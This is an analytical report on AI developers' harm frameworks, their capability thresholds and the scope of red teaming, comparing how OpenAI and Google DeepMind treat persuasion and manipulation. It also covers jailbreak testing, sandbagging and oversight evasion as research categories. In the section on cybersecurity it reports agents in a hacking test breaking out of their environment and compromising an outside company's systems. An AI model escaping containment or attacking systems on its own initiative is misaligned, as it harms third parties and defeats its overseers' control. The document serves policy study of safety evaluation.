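# Harm frameworks of AI developers and the scope of their red teaming

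## How a list of harms becomes a set of tests

Companies that build large AI models keep written lists of the harms people could cause with them. The entries range from fraud and harassment to assistance with a biological weapon. Each company ranks its entries, writes tests for some of them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. This written scheme is called a harm framework. Testers mostly look for the harms listed in the framework, so it largely determines which dangers a company knows about when it releases a model.

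### Terms

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writing safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. General business standards define it more loosely, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A scandal that drives away customers is a risk under the business definition, but under Guide 51 it counts only if it could also harm people. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the Guide 51 definition in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

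Misuse means a person using an AI system to cause harm. The term excludes harm from the system's own errors or goals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London research non-profit GovAI, classes a chatbot's bad health advice as an accident risk and a terrorist's use of a model to develop a biological weapon as a misuse risk.

Red teaming is a structured attempt, by people or programs, to make an AI system cause harm or to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency set red teams to work on classified computer systems in the 1980s, and the practice spread from computer security to AI.

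A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its refusals switched off or bypassed. A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and other protections hold against someone trying to get past them, often with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards. Red teamers may take part in either. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large AI companies support, set out the difference in its December 2024 *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The taxonomy places capability evaluations after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds protections. Testers may retrain the model or attach tools to it to find the upper limit of its capabilities. Safeguard tests come later, rely mostly on prompting, and need repeating whenever the developer changes the protections or gives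 the model a new tool.

Testing only a model's refusals or only its capabilities can mislead. A model may refuse every harmful request but be very dangerous once a jailbreak works. It may also comply with every request but be too weak to do serious harm. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reviews what leading companies disclose and finds that they rarely evaluate a model both with and without its safeguards.

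### Email fraud, from the list to the release decision

Fraud by email is an everyday harm that can pass through every stage. The example here combines the practice of several organisations.

After a developer puts fraud on its list of harms, someone writes a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, by what steps, and where the AI would help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models phishing by a low-skilled attacker who picks a target with money and data worth stealing and gets in by deceiving people, for instance by posing as a colleague or supplier who needs a payment. The paper estimates the risk first with attackers getting no significant help from AI, then with attackers using AI fully. The difference is the marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

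A good threat model also shows which step stops most attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends looking for these bottlenecks so that a developer can concentrate its protections there. In email fraud, the bottleneck might be writing weeks of replies in the victim's own language without making a mistake.

That gives the testers something to measure. To evaluate capability, they could have a version of the model without refusals carry on a fraudulent correspondence, then grade the letters. An uplift study would be stronger evidence. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the method, one group of people gets the model, a control group gets only web search or similar resources, and the difference between the groups indicates the marginal risk. To test the safeguards, red teamers would request the same letters from the version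 meant for release, first openly and then with jailbreaks. They would also have to grade the seriousness of any jailbreak that works. For cyberattacks, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* offers a preliminary scale, open for comment until 21 December 2026. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily an attacker can discover it.

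These scores affect the release only once the developer has set a threshold. Meta's framework sets an outcome threshold for fraud, "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through long-running scams at scale. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework requires further safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains this preference as a compromise between two alternatives. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A numerical limit on risk, like those aviation regulators set per flight hour, would be the most direct guide, but AI has no comparable record of failures to calculate it from.

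The last step is to decide what risk remains with the safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company can release the model as it stands, add protections first, or hold it back. Judgement plays a large part in this decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, explains that some of the company's automated tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold but cannot show that it has, and that the company has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out.

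### Two lists

Most large developers keep two lists of harms. The usage policy sets out what users may do with a product, and is also the list of everyday harms to test for. The frontier safety framework covers only the most severe risks, with capability thresholds and promised safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such frameworks in late 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. METR is a research organisation that helped to shape the idea.

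The second document contains the thresholds that can stop a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. Such commitments are mostly public promises by companies about their own conduct, though OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

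Only very severe harms qualify for the second list. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its 2026 document follows a legal definition with a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most companies therefore cover ordinary email fraud in their usage policies. Meta's frontier framework has a threshold that only the largest form of such fraud meets.

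### The case for a short list

The fullest defence of this arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which the Forum published in June of that year. It gives four features of the risks for which a frontier framework is especially valuable:

1. Heightened marginal risk. The model creates danger beyond what a search engine or another existing tool already offers, for example by letting people with little skill build chemical weapons that once took a state's resources.
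2. Severity and scale. Many people could suffer severe harm, or the economic damage could reach tens of billions of dollars.
3. A credible pathway. Somebody can describe how the model would lead to extreme harm. The event may still be unlikely.
4. Speed or irreversibility. The damage could arrive at once or be impossible to undo, which leaves little time to react.

OpenAI has five criteria of its own, close to these, with the important addition that the risk must be measurable.

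The Forum describes an emerging consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a system that acts against its developers' intentions or rapidly improves itself. Every Forum member's framework covers at least two of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the same pattern across the industry, and notes that a minority of frameworks also cover other domains, including unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation.

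The Forum argues for stopping there partly because it lets companies match their effort to the risk. Nuclear power, finance and national security similarly separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. A frontier framework may also require a company to restrict a release or stop developing a model, and the Forum reserves such drastic measures for irreparable harms. It adds that governments broadly agree on the gravity of these risks, whereas views of other AI harms vary more with culture.

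The objection to a short list is that it leaves too little testing for other harms. Specialists and time before a launch are limited, and a company that has promised not to release a model until it clears the biological and cyber thresholds has a strong incentive to devote them to those two areas. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts are emphasized and which tools are used, so an omission at that stage carries through to the tests. Majumdar and colleagues find that red teaming as a whole has a related problem, because it concentrates on technical flaws in individual models and overlooks how those models interact with users, institutions and other software.

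The Forum replies that many developers also maintain comprehensive policies for a broad spectrum of risks, and that the frontier framework adds another layer of scrutiny. OpenAI likewise writes in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its wider safety work addresses many harms below the severity threshold. The Forum adds that some developers also monitor how people use released models and consult outside experts to find extreme risks they have missed.

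The reply shows that broader policies cover the other harms, but not that anyone tests for them with comparable care. The Frontier Model Forum's report does not describe what those policies require before release, or any result under them that would delay a launch. The Forum is also describing its own members' practice, and its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) gives its main focus as significant risks to public safety and security, including CBRN and advanced cyber threats. The objection is an argument about incentives, though, and only a company's record of tests can show whether it neglects the other harms.

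### Two baselines for marginal risk

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. A developer can compare every new model with the tools available in a fixed year, or with whatever is available now, including rivals' models. Suppose a new model writes flawless scam letters in forty languages. It adds a great deal of risk compared with the tools of 2021, but almost none compared with current tools if three competitors already sell a model that does the same. With the current baseline, the same test result would no longer be a reason to add safeguards.

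Six developers' frameworks in 2025 handled the question differently, as the Forum and Williams and colleagues describe them:

| Developer | Point of comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline for the first assessment; may lower required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 for its "High" biological and chemical threshold; may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable ones |
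| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if publicly available models are as capable and have weaker security |
| Meta | Outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not already make possible |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |

A moving baseline can let total risk rise without any single increase looking large. Suppose each company adds safeguards when its model raises expected deaths from some kind of attack by ten or more a year, and five models from various companies appear in turn, each adding six. Measured against a 2021 baseline, the second model brings the increase to twelve and crosses the threshold. If each company instead compares its model with the best one already on sale, no model crosses the threshold, but after the fifth,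 expected deaths are thirty a year higher than at the start. The Forum calls this "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same process and finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. An earlier paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), warned that if companies also count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

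There are good reasons for a moving baseline. The Forum argues that a fixed one could handicap a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI reason that once a rival has released a dangerous model, strict safeguards on their own models do little to reduce the total danger. To loosen its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the situation, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

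Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a generally sensible measure but doubt this use of it. For misuse, the reasoning holds only if attackers know about the rival's weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A company would also have to judge a competitor's model from outside, and even judging its own can be difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed a threshold. These objections seem strong enough to make a fixed date the safer default. In practice, many tests use neither baseline. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

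### Four ways a risk drops out of red teaming

A risk can be left out of the frontier framework's tests at four points. The developer may still test for it under the usage policy, but those tests have no threshold that could delay the release.

The simplest reason a harm goes untested is that nobody listed it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios. Gaps also occur within listed domains. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum includes cyberattack in its framework, but the Forum found in 2026 that these frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be the most capable of great harm.

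Other risks appear on some list of harms but fall below the severity threshold. If scammers used a model to take $10,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total loss would be $1 billion. OpenAI's 2025 threshold is hundreds of times higher.

A severe harm may also go untested because no accepted test exists. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons among its "Research Categories", for risks that do not yet meet its criteria for regular measurement. The company's 2026 document explains that much of the necessary knowledge is secret and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

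Finally, a developer can assign a risk to post-release monitoring, which means detecting and stopping harmful use once the model is available. OpenAI does this with much of the risk of harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm. This makes some sense because one persuasive post looks like any other, and a campaign may be visible only in the pattern across many accounts. But monitoring can't give the company a reason to delay the release, because it detects problems only after people have started using the model.

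## OpenAI: persuasion leaves the list of tested risks

In December 2023 OpenAI named persuasion as one of four risks to measure before a release, together with cyberattack, CBRN weapons and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, copy itself or carry out AI research without people). Sixteen months later it took persuasion off the list and left manipulation to monitoring. New laws led OpenAI to cover the subject again in 2026, in a separate document and without a capability threshold.

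### Persuasion as a tested risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For persuasion, it compared the model with human persuaders. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, is rare because it takes a great deal of human work, but that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost.

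| Level | How persuasive the model is | Why the level matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Like typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper | Significant help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
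| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. Typical scams belonged to the medium level, so even while OpenAI tracked persuasion, these rules could have blocked the release of a model capable of mass influence, but not of one that was only good at ordinary fraud.

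OpenAI planned to run each evaluation twice, first on a version without safeguards, using prompts or extra training designed to bring out the misuse, and then on a version with safeguards. The persuasion tests were to include deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). The company called its levels speculative. It did not define a "country-wide change agent", and it is hard to think of an experiment that would detect one.

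OpenAI published findings under this scheme with GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It released all six, so if it kept to its own rule, none scored above medium for persuasion with safeguards in place. At the time there was reason to expect higher scores soon. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

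### Version 2

OpenAI published the second version of the framework on 15 April 2025. It replaced the four levels with two capability thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because it had not used them in running the framework. It also stopped judging safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed, and committed to assessing each safeguard separately.

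The definition of severe harm became more exact. In 2023 the company had written of severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". Version 2 put the number in the thousands and left the financial alternative, hundreds of billions of dollars, as it was. A capability now becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible. Somebody can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
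2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. A plausible threat model leads to harm above the severity threshold.
4. Net new. Without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent or repair it.

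Three capabilities qualified for the tracked list: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research on the model itself). Every model that the framework covers goes through automated evaluations in these areas before release. If the results are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. A harm therefore has to be on the tracked list to qualify for the framework's most intensive tests.

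The Research Categories sit below the Tracked Categories. They cover capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and ways to measure these capabilities, and to share summaries where feasible. It sets no High or Critical threshold for them and does not promise to measure them at each release.

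In 2023, the tracked CBRN category included nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI later moved them out of the tracked categories, citing the secrecy that makes them hard to study and a bomb-maker's need for fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply. The company still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about such weapons and tests whether its models refuse to answer them, but the framework no longer calls for a capability evaluation before each release.

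OpenAI did not even make persuasion a Research Category. Parts of the old category remain elsewhere. Social engineering appears in the definition of long-range autonomy, as something a model might need to do during a cyberattack, and deception appears under undermining safeguards. Neither entry covers people using a model to persuade others.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the removal. It already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited its work with C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject. It also wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

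### Three harms against the five criteria

OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. The table below is a reconstruction based on the wording of the criteria, not OpenAI's assessment. It compares help with a biological weapon, which OpenAI tracks, to an election influence operation and fraud against individuals.

| Criterion | Biological weapon | Election influence operation | Fraud against individuals |
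|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. A novice gets laboratory help, makes a known pathogen and releases it | Yes for a swayed election, but the path from there to mass death or economic ruin is long | Yes for many thefts, but doubtful for losses on a national scale |
| Measurable | Yes. Experts have written tests for each stage of the work | Doubtful. Tests can show changed opinions, not changed results | Partly. Testers can grade a scam but not predict the number of victims |
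| Severe | Yes | Probably not | Only at an extreme scale |
| Net new | Yes, if a novice could not have done it with the tools of 2021 | Arguably, because of the lower cost | Arguably, because of the lower cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. Nobody can recall a pathogen | Partly. Influence builds over weeks, but a result is hard to reverse | Probably not. Banks and police can act between one theft and the next |

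Biological risk fits easily on OpenAI's list of tested risks. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical information at five stages, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It believes that a new agent as dangerous as those in the highest US risk class could kill millions of people.

Severity seems to be the criterion that rules out the election case. The definition counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and a stolen election, however serious, is none of these. To bring it within the definition, a threat modeller would have to add a further step, such as the manipulated vote bringing to power a government that starts a war, and each added step makes the pathway less plausible.

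Measurement is the other weak point. An experimenter can record people's opinions before and after they talk to a model, but estimating the effect on an election result would require assumptions about how many voters the campaign reaches, how much they trust it and how the other side responds. By contrast, the net-new criterion probably does not rule persuasion out. Governments paid people to run influence operations long before 2021, but the criterion also covers cost and the type of attacker, and OpenAI itself argued in 2023 that models make persuasion almost free.

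Even a $1 billion scam is hundreds of times too small to meet OpenAI's threshold for economic damage. OpenAI does not explain whether losses from separate thefts count together as one harm. If they do not, no wave of fraud against individuals could qualify.

This reasoning explains why OpenAI would not track persuasion, but not why it left persuasion out of the Research Categories. Nuclear weapons also fall short of the criteria for tracking, most clearly on measurement, yet OpenAI kept them in the Research Categories. The company may have seen potential for severe harm in nuclear weapons but not in persuasion, or it may have thought other teams were better placed to deal with persuasion. The first explanation fits OpenAI's wording better, because the sentence that excludes persuasion refers to its definition of severe harm. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with the critical level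 for persuasion that OpenAI set in 2023, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Such a model could presumably get thousands of people killed. Ordinary influence operations may well belong outside the framework, but OpenAI removed superhuman persuasion too.

### The dispute over the removal

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". The headline slightly overstates the change, since OpenAI continued to prohibit and investigate political manipulation. However, a persuasion test could no longer hold up a release.

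Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society and that medium-level risks belong with other teams at OpenAI. But he argues that no society could cope with a model at the old critical level, even with advance warning, and that OpenAI should not pass responsibility for the high level to others either. He also objects that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems.

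OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for the medium level than for the upper levels. By 2025 it would not have been surprising for a test to show that a model could write like a competent columnist, and monitoring is a sensible way to find an ordinary propaganda campaign. At the upper levels, provenance standards may help a reader judge a news photograph, but they do little for someone talking to a chatbot, who already knows that a machine wrote the words.

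The lack of a good test would have justified ending the persuasion score, but not the research, because OpenAI created the Research Categories for capabilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously. Mowshowitz reports that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, recommended at least continuing the research when it assessed the argument. A chatbot's opinion is not evidence, but the proposal was modest, since no release would have depended on it.

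Another critic questioned how much protection the tracked list provides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2 for its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it says OpenAI does not specify how certain it must be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, listing a capability commits OpenAI to measuring it but does much less to ensure adequate safeguards.

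### Manipulation returns in a second document

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which large developers document how they manage the most serious risks of their models. The older framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as "the foundation" of its approach, stayed in force, so the company now has two frontier safety frameworks that define severe harm differently.

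The new document covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, under which it names influence operations and election interference. For the first three risks, OpenAI estimates probability and severity and sets out three tiers of capability, with examples. It sets no such tiers for harmful manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory" and relies on monitoring to address much of the risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, tests its models for manipulation before release.

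Suppose somebody uses a model to run a coordinated campaign of false messages about a chemical leak, and sixty people die in the panic. The Preparedness Framework does not cover this, both because sixty deaths is far below its threshold of "thousands" and because persuasion is not one of its categories. The Frontier Governance Framework does cover it, because it lists manipulation and its threshold is more than 50 deaths from a single incident to which a model materially contributed. But it has no tier for manipulation, so OpenAI would have to notice the campaign while it was under way.

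If an attacker used the model to disable a hospital's computers and sixty patients died, the death toll would again be too small for the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, even though cyberattack is a Tracked Category. The newer document covers the incident and has cyber tiers, but they add little to the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. The third cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, the second closely follows the High threshold, and the upper biological tiers match in the same way. OpenAI lowered the number of deaths that counts as severe from thousands to 51, but barely changed the level of model ability that marks a new tier. A model below the second tier might still help someone kill sixty people, and the lower severity threshold does not by itself require a test that would detect this.

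Both thresholds also apply only to "a single incident". Sixty deaths in sixty separate poisonings, each planned with the same model, would not meet the threshold of 50. A fraud scheme could take several billion dollars in total and still miss the $1 billion threshold if each theft counted as its own incident. OpenAI could choose to include such cases, because it presents the figures as part of a wider definition, "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

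### Cybersecurity comes first in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as reaching its High threshold for cybersecurity. That summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack showed that these hacking abilities could do damage outside a laboratory, although it was not misuse, since no person directed it.

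On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development, expand its tests, and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

The designation followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

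OpenAI based the decision on extensive tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently publicized flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days in the process. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that, once the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

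These published examples come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI relied on its own judgement of all its evidence to conclude that Astra can do the same across many critical systems. The company had also made the definition of the critical level easier to meet since 2023. The corresponding condition was then zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which Astra's published results do not show.

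Red teamers and automated attackers then tested the safeguards. In OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra doesn't refuse every such request, the company also relies on classifiers that screen requests and on stricter rules for accounts it considers risky. OpenAI repeated its tests of previously discovered jailbreaks and began a new wave of red teaming. It also placed tempting targets in the infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to find out whether Astra would attack on its own initiative. Astra went after them in none of the tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 56%.

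OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release, but initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the company expected the protections to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

These measures delayed training and took additional computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. It estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

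A break-in and strong test results are good reasons to put cybersecurity first, and nothing comparable is on record for persuasion. But OpenAI could recognise the danger in Astra because it had defined levels of cyber ability since 2023 and had built tests for them. After April 2025 it had no equivalent scale for persuasion, so it could release a model with a similar jump in persuasive ability without crossing any threshold it had set.

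### The preparedness team and the missing third version

OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff in the same months. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects.

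The three subjects the spokesperson named are the three Tracked Categories. This may only reflect the brevity of a statement to a journalist, but it is consistent with OpenAI dividing the work according to its list. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that it had not yet listed. Specialists in the listed subjects are not the obvious people to conduct that search. Constantin observes that after the change "no single team now holds the whole picture", and harms outside every specialist's subject are the most likely to be neglected as a result.

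On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite. The plans OpenAI described cover the monitoring, alignment and security of powerful models during training as well as after release, but do not include a longer list of misuses.

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but Astra reached one before the revision. The delay matters because version 2 gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level. For Critical capabilities, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra, continued some of it under tighter controls, and described its new safeguards in blog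 posts. It is debatable whether those posts meet the framework's standard.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a training run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) covers containing models during research, monitoring their use inside the company, and protecting against misuse after release. As of early December 2026, the second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was still the latest, and persuasion is in neither its Tracked nor its Research Categories.

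## Google DeepMind: manipulation tested before release

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tested risks, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. The company now runs experiments on paid participants to measure how much a new Gemini model can change people's minds, and a strong enough result could delay the model's release.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

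Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026) covers three kinds of misuse: CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. A fourth domain covers models that speed up AI research or escape human control.

The main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities the model would need. Unlike OpenAI, it does not define severe harm by a number of deaths or dollars.

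Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for risks of significant but less than severe harm. Only two of the four domains have this tier. OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories are the risks OpenAI takes most seriously.

| Domain | Critical level | Lower, tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Yes, for attacks causing significant harm |
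| Cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation | One exploratory level, defined below | None |
| AI research and misalignment | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Yes, for models able to evade basic oversight |

A model that could help swindle thousands of people, but not cause harm on a severe scale, therefore does not reach any level in the manipulation domain. The framework treats a model below every level as acceptable to release, although Google's other policies still apply. The company says it may add tracked levels for more risks as its threat models develop.

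Before the first general release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", based on its threat models, to measure how close the model is to each critical level. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment. A model that crosses the alert threshold gets closer analysis and usually more safeguards. If it reaches the critical level, the company must assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place and write a safety case before an internal governance body decides whether to release it.

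Later versions of a model go through the full assessment again only if they have become materially more capable. The company judges this from factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and sometimes also runs lighter versions of the early warning tests. This approach seems better suited to detecting gains in hacking ability than in persuasiveness, since a developer could make a model more persuasive by changing how it converses, without improving its mathematics or coding.

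### The definition and the reasons for it

A model reaches the critical level for manipulation if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur "over the course of interactions with the model" and reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

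The condition about interactions covers only people in conversation with a model. If somebody used Gemini to write ten thousand fake posts for a social network, for example, the condition would exclude the people who read them, because they would never have interacted with the model.

Google DeepMind explains only briefly why it added the level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that people could misuse a powerfully manipulative model to cause severe harm, and that the new level puts the company's earlier research on AI manipulation into practice. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that models are getting better at natural conversation. Neither post explains how a conversation could lead to severe harm.

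Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists economic, physical, psychological and societal harms, including damage to democracy. It explains that the company concentrated on the areas where its own experts thought the chance of severe harm was least remote. The framework calls its capability level for manipulation exploratory and the research "nascent". Google DeepMind has committed to looking for this risk but has not claimed that the danger is close.

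### The test of Gemini 3 Pro

For the November 2025 release of Gemini 3 Pro, the company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online research panel. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. All participants rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers also recorded whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

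On most measures, the chatbots changed people's views and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards. But Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold. The result rules out a large jump in persuasive power between the two models, but a study with a few hundred participants could easily have missed a modest one.

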